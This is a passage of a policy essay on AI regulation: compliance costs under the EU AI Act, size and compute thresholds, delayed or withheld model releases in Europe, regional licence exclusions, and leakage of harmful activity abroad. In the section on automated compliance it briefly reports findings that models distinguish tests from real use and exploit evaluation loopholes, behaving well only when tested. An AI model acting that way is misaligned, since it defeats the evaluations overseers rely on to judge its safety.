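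Estimates of compliance costs for the same company can differ more than tenfold depending on the method. *The AI Act*, a consultancy study by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, models an AI provider with 150 staff and €23.2 million in revenue. Scaling up the support study's 17% gave a cost of €4 million and a need for 71 full-time staff, which is hardly believable because the firm has only 50 developers. Applying the percentage to research spending alone gave €611,000. Adding up the cost of the actual tasks and software subscriptions gave €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue, and a need for fewer than three staff. Help from publicly funded innovation hubs would lower that cost to €229,444.

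| Source | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | One system, at a firm that already follows good practice | €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for any outside check |
| European Commission's support study | One system, at a firm that does none of the work already | €29,277 |
| Pellegrino and colleagues | A provider with 150 staff, counted task by task | €301,200 |
| CEPS | A new quality management system | €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year |
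| Mueller | A small firm with one high-risk system and no quality management system | Up to €400,000 |
| The Parliament Magazine | A firm with 50 staff | €320,000–600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year |

Most of the figures are consistent once it is clear which costs each one includes. A firm that already has a quality management system probably pays a few tens of thousands of euros per AI system, and a firm without one pays a few hundred thousand.

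The burden depends on the firm's size. The Commission reports that a small or medium-sized European company produces on average €174,000 of value added a year, compared with €69,000 for one with fewer than ten staff and €71.6 million for a large company. The cost it estimates, €6,000 to €7,000, would equal about 4% of annual value added for the average small or medium-sized firm and 9% for the smallest firms. A new quality management system would cost more than either group's average annual value added. These averages include shops and builders, so an AI company would usually produce more. The Commission still concludes that the rules "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs", though it concedes that the available support wouldn't fully offset the costs. It says that whether those costs deter some firms depends on competition in each market.

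The Commission also argued that it doesn't matter whether the law puts the cost on the developer or the customer, because developers will pass it on in their prices. The argument holds when every firm bears the cost equally, but a small firm that pays €220,000 for its only product can't raise its price to cover that when a larger competitor spreads the cost of the same work over 20 products.

The cost of complying with Europe's data protection law is a rough check on the Commission's estimate for an AI system, because small firms have actually paid it. In a survey the Commission cites, 40% of small and medium-sized firms spent more than €10,000 on compliance in the first year, and 16% spent more than €50,000. A sizeable minority spent well above the Commission's estimate.

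### What firms report and what language models guess

The best-known surveys of companies come from ACT | The App Association, a trade association with a stake in the results. Its two surveys covered more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, the UK and the US. In Europe, 58% of AI developers said that regulation had delayed a launch, and more than a third said they had removed or downgraded features to comply. In the United States, 44% reported delays.

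The 14-point difference is a better guide to the effect of Europe's heavier rules than the 58%, because nearly half of American developers also blame regulation. But the difference can't be attributed to AI safety documentation. ACT counts data protection and competition law among the causes, the AI Act's high-risk duties haven't begun, and British firms don't have to follow the Act at home.

ACT's estimates of the money lost are much weaker. It reports that European firms lose an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year, mostly because AI models that would have saved them money arrive late. ACT multiplies a typical firm's operating costs of $1.75 million by the length of the delay and by four percentages, including the share of firms that save money with AI (85%) and the share that face delays (60%). But it leaves out how much the firms save, which its own survey put at 8.9% of costs, so it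 in effect assumes that AI could eliminate all of a firm's costs. Including the 8.9% cuts the loss from a three-month delay from $78,000 to about $7,000, and from a year's delay from $313,000 to about $28,000.

Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked three AI models (ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply with three rules. Two were California privacy rules, one on risk assessments and one on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The third was the federal reporting proposal for large models.

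| Hours in the first year | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Californian rule on automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that official estimates are systematically too low. The table supports this only in part, because ChatGPT's figures are sometimes below the official ones and Claude's estimate for the federal rule is four times ChatGPT's. All of these numbers are estimates, not records of what companies did. The models' estimates may also reflect trade association complaints in their training data.

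They agree better about later years. California's economists expected the risk assessment to take 18 to 36 hours in each year after the first, while the estimates from all three models were at least 40 hours, and those from Claude and Grok were 150 to 240. If the models are right, the gap in later years matters more than the first-year gap, because recurring costs are the ones that make it harder for firms to survive.

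Rinehart's other evidence is better. Official paperwork estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. He also points out that California priced the work at in-house wages, an average of $56.40 an hour, while many small businesses would have to hire consultants at about $148. At 120 hours, a risk assessment costs $6,768 at the first rate and $17,760 at the second. Small firms that hire consultants would therefore pay more for the same document, which adds to the disadvantage they already have when a cost is fixed.

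### Compliance against computing and capital

Frontier AI development was already concentrated before any of these laws applied. The Future Society counted only six private companies that had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP as of December 2023, and only two that had passed 10^25. There were so few because developers needed tens or hundreds of millions of euros for chips and engineers, which most companies couldn't raise.

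The selection model gives a rough estimate of how many firms compliance costs could remove. In the version with many weak firms and a few very strong ones, compliance costs equal to 0.07% of fixed costs would remove fewer than one firm in a thousand, and costs of 1.5% would remove about one in 70. Compliance takes up 12% of the budget of the start-up with €7 million, and the number of firms like it would fall by about a tenth. So compliance may matter for small model developers, but at the frontier the price of computing determines who takes part.

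Application builders don't train large models, so they have no training bill that far exceeds the cost of compliance. If firms have €1 million a year of other fixed costs, the Commission's figure of €6,000 to €7,000 would reduce their number by less than 1%. A bill of €222,000, which includes a new quality management system, would reduce it by about 18%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because firms in the model pay the same cost every year, while most of the €222,000 falls in the first. They do show that the concentration claim is more plausible for hiring tools and credit software than for the frontier models that dominate the debate.

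The same comparison suggests that subsidised computing would do more than cheaper paperwork to help new laboratories reach the frontier, while shared quality management would do more for application builders. Some participants in the Commission's workshop proposed a platform on which small firms could share the costs of quality management, and others mentioned Singapore, which subsidises testing for small firms.

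### What thresholds do to firms

Lawmakers mostly deal with these costs by exempting smaller firms, which gives those firms an incentive to stay small enough to remain exempt.

The standard example is France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, and far more firms have 49 employees than 50. Using records from 1995 to 2007, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Small firms gained overall, while workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms lost. Productive firms that stop growing at 49 employees leave customers to less productive firms.

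California's $500 million revenue test is unlikely to make companies turn away customers to stay below it. If the stricter duties cost about $1.5 million, as The Future Society's figure for a 10^26 FLOP model suggests, that is 0.3% of revenue at the threshold.

The computing thresholds are easier to avoid. A laboratory that planned to train a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP could cut the run by a few percent, lose little capability and escape the EU's heavier duties, unless the AI Office designated the model anyway. Researchers could look for a cluster of models just below the threshold, like the cluster of French firms with 49 employees, but there are still few models to count.

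A threshold fixed in FLOP also catches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves, a model that cost $100 million to train costs $50 million, but its developer has the same duties. O'Keefe and Frazier note that SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this by covering only models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train.

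Europe's 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, further eases the rules for application builders. It accepts simpler technical documents and lets small and mid-sized companies scale their quality management systems to their size, according to ACT. That reduces the only cost large enough to drive firms out, though the savings will depend on how small an acceptable system can be. The amendment also gives these companies priority in regulatory sandboxes. The Commission's assessment cites a study of a financial sandbox in which firms raised 15% more capital in the two years after entering, although regulators may have picked firms that were already promising.

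The Omnibus doesn't change the duties on general-purpose models, so small firms that train their own still have to meet them. ACT also warns that Europe has too few bodies qualified to assess high-risk products. If those bodies get more work than they can handle, they will probably charge more or take longer, and a start-up with only a few months of cash can't wait long.

### Open weights and the risk below the line

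The Parliament's draft also covered models released under free and open licences. Article 53 of the final Act exempts these models from most of the technical documentation if the developer publishes the weights and basic information about the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and the exemption doesn't apply to models subject to the Act's heavier duties.

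This helps small developers, many of whom publish their weights, but it can move work to the firms that build on their models. The Commission's support study noted that a company using someone else's AI component may not have the training data or records it needs for its own file, and would have to get them from the original developer. A developer that has no duty to write the documentation may have nothing to hand over. The application builder then has to test the model itself, avoid high-risk uses, or choose a model from a large laboratory that supplies the paperwork, which would send business to the market leaders.

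Exemptions also leave some danger unregulated. O'Keefe and Frazier report a continuing debate about whether thresholds miss smaller, narrower models, such as specialised biology models, that carry similar risks. Training compute has also become a poorer measure of capability. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to work out an answer. That computing doesn't count towards a training threshold. Two models trained with the same number of FLOP can therefore differ greatly in capability, depending on how long each is allowed to reason.

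So over time, a fixed threshold comes to cover companies that can't easily afford the duties and to exempt models that are more dangerous than their training compute suggests. Some researchers propose regulating companies by their total spending on AI research and computing instead. That would spare small firms more reliably and cover a large laboratory's smaller models, but it would miss a dangerous model from a small company. Testing models' capabilities would identify such a model, but the tests are expensive, which brings back the cost that the exemption was meant to avoid.

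### Whether AI will do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, argue that this trade-off will ease because AI will soon do much of the compliance work. AI agents should be able to run safety evaluations, look for flaws in other models, monitor incidents, draft transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators.

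They don't expect automation to eliminate the cost. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, and some tests need people to try to misuse a model. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, automation can't shorten the wait.

Based on The Future Society's figures, if AI removed four-fifths of the cost of in-house evaluation and documentation but none of the cost of outside testing, the combined cost for a 10^24 FLOP model would fall from €0.82 million to about €0.25 million. That would be a drop from 12% to 3.5% of the start-up's €7 million budget. Outside testing would then make up about two-fifths of the remaining cost.

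O'Keefe and Frazier's main proposal is the "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until software can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that could help an untrained person make a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, be available to every regulated firm on fair terms, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. Revenue and computing thresholds limit which firms pay for compliance to rich ones, whereas this clause would limit how much any firm pays.

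O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the danger that a harmful capability arrives before the test for it. They also note that a malicious developer could use an automated pathogen test to train a model to score well on it, and that a few vendors could charge high prices if regulators approved only their tools. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A tool that meets the 1% standard with today's models might therefore miss a later model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

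Automation may not help small firms most. A large laboratory can use its best models before anyone else and already has staff who know what a regulator will accept. A start-up would have to buy the tools, but it would save the consultants' fees that Rinehart describes. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest giving firms that build compliance tools early access to restricted models, which would narrow the laboratories' lead.

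Europe's postponement of its high-risk duties may provide an accidental test of whether better software can lower compliance costs. Software will have more time to improve before small firms have to comply, though the start date doesn't depend on that improvement. If the price of a quality management system for a ten-person company falls sharply by December 2027, the largest cost in the European estimates will have shrunk before most small firms have to pay it.

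## Why developers withhold models from a regulated market

Some developers could easily afford to comply but still decide not to sell. French exporters did the same when a country introduced a harsh technical rule, and those with many other markets were the most likely to leave. An AI developer can leave a market at even lower cost, by switching off access there.

### Four ways to respond

When a large market regulates AI, a foreign developer can sell a compliant version everywhere, make a separate version for that market, launch there later, or stay out. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides this choice into whether to stay in the market and, if so, whether to sell the compliant version in other countries too, though in practice firms make the two decisions together. The paper's decision tree leaves out delay, but the paper mentions that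 a firm might build for other markets first and take on Europe's compliance costs later.

Suppose an American developer expects a new model to earn €300 million in its first year outside Europe and €100 million inside it. Complying costs €5 million. The compliant version does a little less, so selling it everywhere would lose 4% of sales outside Europe, or €12 million. Maintaining two versions would avoid that loss but cost €8 million.

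The developer also isn't sure the compliant version is legal. In 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million under the GDPR. A one-in-eight chance of a fine that size has an expected cost of about €93 million.

| Choice | Earnings if the law is clear | Earnings with a one-in-eight chance of the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the product everywhere | €383 million | €290 million |
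| Make a separate European version | €387 million | €294 million |
| Launch the separate version three months late, after the regulator has approved it | €362 million | €362 million |
| Stay out of Europe | €300 million | €300 million |

If the law is clear, the developer launches at once. If the law is unclear, the developer does best to wait, provided the regulator answers within three months. If no answer is coming, launching late only postpones the risk, and the developer does slightly better by staying out of the market. The €5 million cost of compliance hardly affects these choices.

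The decision to withhold a model depends heavily on the size of the likely fine. Google's first large GDPR fine was €50 million, and at the same odds, a fine that size would have an expected cost of only about €6 million, too little to delay a launch. The decision also depends on how much the European market is worth to the company. A company that gives its model away earns little directly from European users, so even a small legal risk can be enough to keep the model out.

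### One version for every market

Companies that follow European rules everywhere they operate spread those rules to countries that never passed them. In *The Brussels Effect*, the law professor Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU exports its standards this way without treaties or other governments' cooperation. She later set out five conditions for this in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021).

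For its rules to spread abroad, a jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, institutions that can write and enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. It must also regulate something that can't easily move away. Bradford thinks Europe's consumer rules have spread further than America's financial rules partly because consumers are less mobile than capital. Companies must also find it better to run one version of a product than several. Bradford calls this non-divisibility, and its causes can be legal, technical or economic. A global merger, for example, can't go ahead in one country and not in another. Some companies could split their products but keep a single standard to protect their reputation.

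AI only partly meets the last condition. A developer trains a model once, so a safety evaluation done for Europe also covers the same model in Brazil or Japan without further work. OpenAI, for example, uses a single governance framework for both California and the European Code of Practice. But access to a finished model is very easy to restrict by region, so a developer can stay out of a regulated market with little effort.

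Bradford is probably right that few global companies can afford not to trade in the EU, but they decide product by product what to sell there. Google, for example, can sell dozens of services in Europe and withhold one.

Siegmann and Anderljung applied a version of Bradford's conditions to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They expected companies to offer some compliant products worldwide, particularly medical devices, some systems for managing workers, and legal technology. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government applications, whose markets are more regional. They thought the duties most likely to spread were those on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. A label telling users that they are talking to a chatbot could stay in Europe, because developers can leave it off elsewhere.

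Siegmann and Anderljung base their reasoning on what they call early forking, where a firm must change something basic at the start of development to produce a compliant version. Changing a label is a late fork and costs little. Retraining a model without certain data is an early fork, and would leave the developer running two projects instead of one. Siegmann and Anderljung expected high forking costs to push firms towards a single compliant version. But if a firm has already trained the model and the rule applies to the training data, the same costs can push the firm out of the market.

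Siegmann and Anderljung thought most firms would stay in Europe. They estimated that a regulation that raised costs by 10% might reduce the average AI company's profit margin, which some venture capitalists put at 50% to 60%, to between 40% and 50%. A firm with that margin still makes money in Europe, though investors may prefer markets with higher returns. Siegmann and Anderljung also predicted that large firms with compliance departments would keep investing in Europe while smaller ones cut back, which is a milder version of the claim that compliance rules concentrate development.

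The forecast dates from August 2022, before ChatGPT, when the draft law had no specific duties for general-purpose models. It was right that Europe might add some, but it was about rules on risk management and documentation. The models that companies have since kept out of Europe ran into trouble mostly with a different law.

### The record of 375 releases

The best evidence on withheld models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation where Anderljung was head of policy when the 2022 report appeared. The study covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK at the same time as the United States and, if it didn't, used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

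GovAI found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. These shares come to about 41 and 26 models, which add up to nearly the study's total of 68 cases, so the study appears to count a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. GovAI tentatively judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 of these cases. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that wasn't ready, and the other three fall in neither group.

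Regulation was the main cause of 56 late or missing releases. These make up 82% of all late or missing releases, but only about 7.5% of the 750 possible releases (375 models in each of two markets).

The gaps rarely affected the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The EU waited once, in 2024, when Anthropic took 71 days to open its Claude 3 Opus web app to Europeans. Even then, developers in the EU could build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) as soon as Americans could.

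Meta had the worst record. It delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

Data protection law was the main barrier to releasing frontier models in Europe, especially the question of whether developers may train models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models, probably because photographs and recordings capture people's faces and voices. GovAI's June 2026 study found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any other law besides data protection law, had delayed a release (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). Companies blame a wider set of laws, most often citing the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act alongside the data protection rules (Markeviciute, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

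The study's most useful comparison is between the EU and the UK, which have broadly the same data protection law because the UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. Companies still held back more models from the EU. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. In the example above, a developer that faces an unclear law and a real chance of a large fine delays its release or stays out of the market, whatever the cost of compliance.

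Further evidence of slowness comes from Ireland, whose data protection authority has particular responsibility for Google and Facebook. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 98% of the major cases referred to the authority remained unresolved.

The UK is not a perfect comparison, though, because the EU has many more languages to support and applies the Digital Markets Act. But the EU is also a much larger market, which should make companies less willing to skip it. They skipped it more often anyway, which makes the legal explanation more convincing.

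Delays have become rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in either market. Several models did go only to selected organisations, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, but that is a restriction on everyone without an invitation. (US export controls also interrupted European access to some Anthropic models.)

GovAI suggests two reasons for the decline. AI companies have grown from research groups into commercial firms with legal departments and more reason to sell widely, and regulators have explained how data protection law applies to the companies' products. The likely effect of the AI Act depends on which reason explains the decline. If it is the companies' growth, they should cope with the next law too. If it is the clearer guidance, a new law with vague duties could cause delays again until regulators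 explain what it requires.

### What the count leaves out

The study covers only four large American companies, so it can't directly test the concentration claim. Critics worry most about small and foreign developers, but the data include no Chinese developers, and a start-up that never offered its model in Europe would not appear in them. The study does show how often the firms best able to comply chose to wait or stay away.

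GovAI inferred the causes from public sources, which may overstate or understate the role of regulation. A company lobbying against a law gains by blaming that law for a delay, even if its real problem was a lack of chips. Another company may have a legal reason for a delay that its lawyers prefer not to publish. Attributing a delay to regulation is therefore more reliable where the product met the same technical conditions in the UK and the EU but was unavailable only in the EU.

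The study also measures delays only against the United States. American companies often launch at home first, so some of the European delays might have happened without any regulation. Counting how often the same models reached Canada or Japan late would show how many. The study counts every release equally, so a minor update weighs as much as a company's best model.

The study counts models, so it can miss products and features. A January article in Fortune (2025) complained that OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in the EU and the UK, and listed Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features among earlier delays. Sora isn't a language model, and Copilot and Apple's features are products built on models. People in the EU may be unable to use such a feature even if programmers there can access the model behind it.

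The most serious gap for the safety debate is that the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the eight-year record. They began in August 2025, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the record ends. The finding that the AI Act caused no clear delays therefore covers only the period before enforcement.

### Launches since August 2026

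Most of the evidence since enforcement began comes from individual launches. The clearest case is Google's Gemini Spark, a feature that carries out tasks on the web for its user. Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*, reported on 9 September that Google had blocked it across the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK without giving a reason.

The AI Act probably isn't the whole explanation, because it doesn't apply in Switzerland or the UK. Both have data protection laws much like the EU's, and a tool that visits websites for someone handles a lot of personal data. Google may equally have treated Europe as one sales region. Blocking Spark, which is a feature, doesn't keep the underlying Gemini models from European developers.

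Meta launched a personal agent called Muse the same week, starting in the United States, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). This is weak evidence about the effect of European law, because Meta also left out Canada and Australia. It may have wanted to start in its home market while it found out how much the computing would cost.

Neither case shows a company withholding a frontier model because of safety documentation, but the two cases don't rule it out. Both launches came within six weeks of the start of enforcement, and the developers most worried about the Commission's new powers may be the least likely to say so.

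### Meta's licence for Llama

Meta's decisions explain much of GovAI's count and show how a company can withhold even a model that it gives away. In 2024 Meta said it would not release the coming multimodal version of Llama, its family of open-weight models, in the EU. That version processes images as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. It still planned to release the model in the UK, which suggests that the wording of data protection law was not the obstacle.

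Meta restricts Llama 4 in the EU through its licence, because a company can't block a region from files that anyone can copy. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to any multimodal model in the family from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. People who only use a product that contains the model are exempt.

The exception has odd results. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based in Texas may build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in France, even if its own engineers do the work in a Paris office. A French company may not build a competing app on the model, although a subsidiary outside the EU could if its European affiliates took no part in developing or distributing the product.

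French consumers therefore lose very little under this licence, but French developers lose a free model that their foreign competitors can use to compete with them in France. This harm comes from a large American supplier deciding that European customers of its model aren't worth the legal risk, whereas critics usually describe small European firms failing because compliance costs too much.

The licence also favours companies whose principal place of business is outside the EU, which European law itself doesn't do. A founder who depended on Llama would have a reason to incorporate in London or New York and run the company from there. It's unclear whether any founder moved for this reason, as developers had other open-weight models to choose from.

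Meta has since relaxed its position. On 9 July 2026 it renamed its Llama API the Meta Model API and removed the ban on EU developers using multimodal models through it, according to *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). This standard open-source licence doesn't exclude any region.

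According to Meta's developer site, the old restriction still applies to the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. A European start-up can now download Muse Glimmer or pay for Meta's hosted models, but it can't build on a downloaded copy of Llama 4's multimodal models.

The timing suggests that the AI Act was not the main reason for Meta's European exclusions. Meta had refused to sign the Code of Practice, and it dropped its main exclusions in the weeks just before and after the Commission gained the power to fine it. If fear of the Act had been the main reason, we would expect Meta to have tightened them. The evidence better fits GovAI's account, in which companies grew more comfortable as data protection law became clearer. It isn't conclusive, because Muse Glimmer is fairly small and may fall below the threshold for the Act's heavier duties.

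Meta has also combined a delay with a separate version. McKay reports in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* that the company's chatbot reached Europe after a long dispute with privacy regulators. The European version offered only chat, in six languages, which was less than American users already had. Meta had not used EU users' data to train it.

### Tencent's licence for Hunyuan

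The Chinese company Tencent put a broader exclusion in the community licence for several of its Hunyuan models, including the video generator it released in December 2024. The licence applies worldwide except in the EU, the UK and South Korea, and forbids using the models or their output in those places.

Meta's clause depends on where the developer is based, while Tencent's depends on where people use the model, so under Tencent's terms the Texas company couldn't put the model in an app for French customers. Consumers in the excluded countries lose more than they do under Meta's clause, but local developers don't have to compete in their home market with foreign developers who can use the model.

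Tencent gives no reason in the licence for its choice of countries. All three have comprehensive data protection laws, and the UK has no general AI law, which again suggests that AI safety rules aren't the common factor. But Tencent didn't exclude Japan or Brazil, which also have data protection laws, so data protection is only a guess at the reason. Tencent sets terms for each release, so a later Hunyuan model may have different ones.

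Both licences are hard to enforce. A student in Seoul or Madrid can download the files, and neither company is likely to find out. The exclusions mostly bind businesses whose customers, investors or lawyers will ask where the model came from. The exclusions probably do more to protect Tencent and Meta from a regulator's claim that they supplied the European market than to keep the models out of Europe.

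### What withholding does to the market and to safety

European users get fewer products or get them later, which is a drawback of regulation. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should take delays in access into account when they design AI rules. The harm depends on the alternatives, since a 71-day wait for one company's web app matters less when a competitor's model is almost as good.

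The effect on concentration depends on which firm leaves. In a market where four firms hold 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of sales, the HHI, the usual measure of concentration, is 4,200. If the second firm withholds its product and the others pick up its customers in proportion to their size, the leader's share rises to 75% and the HHI to about 5,940. If the leader withholds instead, the remaining shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, and the HHI falls to 3,750 even though customers have lost the most popular product.

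Siegmann and Anderljung point out that barriers to entry also protect the profits of companies that succeed in Europe. A firm that has already satisfied European regulators gains whenever a rival stays away. Something similar happened after the GDPR, when Google gained market share as websites dropped smaller web technology vendors.

Withholding is much weaker evidence of where development takes place. Meta would have trained Llama 4 with the same engineers and computers even if a company in Lyon had been allowed to use it. Google didn't move any work out of Europe by blocking Spark there.

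Withholding a model may even make relocation less likely. A developer that can avoid a law by blocking a region has little reason to pay to move its staff, and a developer already outside the region has nothing to move.

A company that keeps a model out of Europe can avoid the European evaluation duties for that model while people elsewhere keep using it. Someone in another country could still use the model to attack a European hospital's computers, so Europeans would face part of the risk without their regulator having any say over it. Other laws may fill the gap, since California's SB 53 would still apply to a large developer in that state.

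A short delay can be a sign that a safety law is working, if the developer uses the time to test the model and fix the problems it finds. The delays in the GovAI study offer little evidence of this because they mostly concerned personal data. A future count of delays would need to record what developers did while they waited.

Developers cannot avoid a rule on research itself by withholding a model from the market. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that if European law applied directly to research and development, whether or not a product was on sale, research would probably leave the EU.

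## When regulation moves harmful activity abroad

If a law on research drove laboratories out of Europe, the world could become safer or more dangerous. Some of the work might stop, some might continue in a country with similar rules, and some in a country with none. The outcome depends heavily on leakage, the share of the activity lost at home that reappears elsewhere. Economists have no good measurements of leakage for AI, but they have studied it for decades in polluting industries and more recently in bank lending.

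### How activity leaks

A company can move a factory or research team abroad, or keep its existing plant running and build the next one in another country. Sometimes no company moves anything, but foreign producers that the rule doesn't bind grow as the regulated firms shrink. OpenAI's warning about Chinese developers was about this last case.

Plant closures are easy to see, but a researcher who counted only closures could miss most of the leakage, because an old plant can run for decades after its owner stops investing in it. Growth by foreign producers appears in trade figures, but those figures also change with wages, exchange rates and raw material prices.

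### When leakage raises total harm

Some leakage doesn't mean that a rule has failed. Call H the amount of activity at home before the rule, and r the harm that each unit of it does. The rule cuts harm per unit to r′ and reduces home activity by Δ (delta). A share L of the lost activity reappears abroad, where each unit does harm q. Total harm then changes by:

−(r − r′)(H − Δ) − rΔ + qLΔ

The activity that stays becomes safer, which gives the (r − r′) term. The activity that leaves no longer does harm at home, which gives −rΔ. Part of that activity does harm abroad instead, which adds qLΔ.

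Suppose a country has 100 units of activity, each doing 1 unit of harm. A rule cuts the harm per unit to 0.8 and drives out 10 units of activity. Four of those reappear abroad, where each does 3 units of harm. The 90 units that stay do 18 less harm than before, the loss of the other 10 cuts harm at home by another 10, and the four that reappear add 12 abroad. Total harm falls by 16. But if the rule produces only paperwork, so that harm per unit at home stays at 1, the reduction of 18 disappears and total harm rises by 2.

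| Leakage rate (L) | Harm per unit abroad (q) | Change in harm if the rule makes activity 20% safer | Change in harm if the rule produces only paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | −25 | −7 |
| 0.4 | 1 | −24 | −6 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −16 | +2 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 0 | +18 |
| 1.0 | 3 | +2 | +20 |

Leakage rarely cancels the benefit of a rule that works. With L at 0.4 and q at 3, half of the country's activity would have to leave before total harm rose. The paperwork rule adds 2 units of harm, but cutting harm per unit of activity by a little over 2% would offset that.

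If foreign producers do no more harm per unit than home producers did before the rule, and foreign output rises by no more than home output falls, moving activity abroad can't raise total harm, however strict the home rule is. So weaker rules in other countries aren't enough to show that leakage makes things worse.

Critics of AI rules expect the riskiest work to leave, which the example does not assume. Suppose the 10 units of work that leave each did 3 units of harm, and the other 90 did 70 in total. If harm per unit of work again triples abroad, the four units that reappear there do 36 units of harm. A rule that makes the remaining work 20% safer then reduces total harm from 100 to 92, half the reduction in the earlier example, and a rule that produces only paperwork raises it to 106.

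The formula suits harms that add up, such as lead in the air. It also works fairly well for catastrophes if r and q stand for each unit's small chance of causing one. But it doesn't account for who suffers. In the original example, harm at home falls by 28 and harm abroad rises by 12, so the rule looks even better than it should to the government that passed it.

### Why early pollution studies found little

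The pollution haven effect is the movement of dirty production to countries with weak environmental rules. Economists had trouble finding it for years. Some studies found that industries with high pollution control costs were leading exporters. The usual explanations were that these costs were too small to matter, or that strict rules pushed firms into innovations that paid for themselves.

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, instead blamed the methods of early studies, most of which compared industries at a single point in time. Canada has natural resources that suit dirty industries such as pulp mills, and Mexico had cheap labour that suited cleaner ones. The United States therefore tended to import dirty goods from Canada, where rules were strict, and clean goods from Mexico, where they were presumably lax. This pattern would exist without regulation,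 so it hides any effect regulation has.

Leakage also distorts the usual measure of how strict pollution rules are, which is firms' spending on pollution control as a share of value added. Suppose a sector has two industries of equal size, one spending 1% on pollution control and the other 5%, for an average of 3%. New rules double both figures, and the dirtier industry moves abroad. The sector's average falls to 2%, so regulation appears to have loosened while imports rose. The same could happen with AI, because a survey of compliance costs among the developers that stayed would leave out those that found the costs too high.

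Levinson and Taylor used data on about 130 US manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986. They compared each sector with itself over time to remove the effect of fixed advantages such as Canada's forests. Sectors whose pollution control costs rose most had the largest increases in net imports (imports minus exports) from both Canada and Mexico.

To deal with the distorted cost measure, they also predicted each sector's costs from conditions in the states where it was concentrated in 1977, such as incomes and pollution from other industries. These conditions affect how strictly a state regulates but shouldn't directly affect one sector's trade. This method raised the estimates. For the average sector, higher pollution control costs added about $14 million a year to net imports from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada, roughly a tenth of the growth in trade over the period.

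The method's predictors failed a standard statistical test of whether they were all valid, so some may have affected trade directly. But the effect stayed positive in seven alternative versions of the calculation, with estimates for Mexico between about half and twice the main one. These results are reasonable evidence that the effect exists but much weaker evidence of its exact size.

Most of the extra imports came from Canada, a rich country with strict rules of its own. For that trade, q was probably close to r, so the shift would have done little extra damage, though trade data can't confirm this. *Pollution Havens* (2022), a paper from Oxford University's Smith School, notes that studies of this kind consistently find that stricter US policy raises net imports, but don't consider how or where it changes foreign production or pollution. They show that some leakage occurs, but they don't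 measure L or q.

### Battery recycling in Mexico

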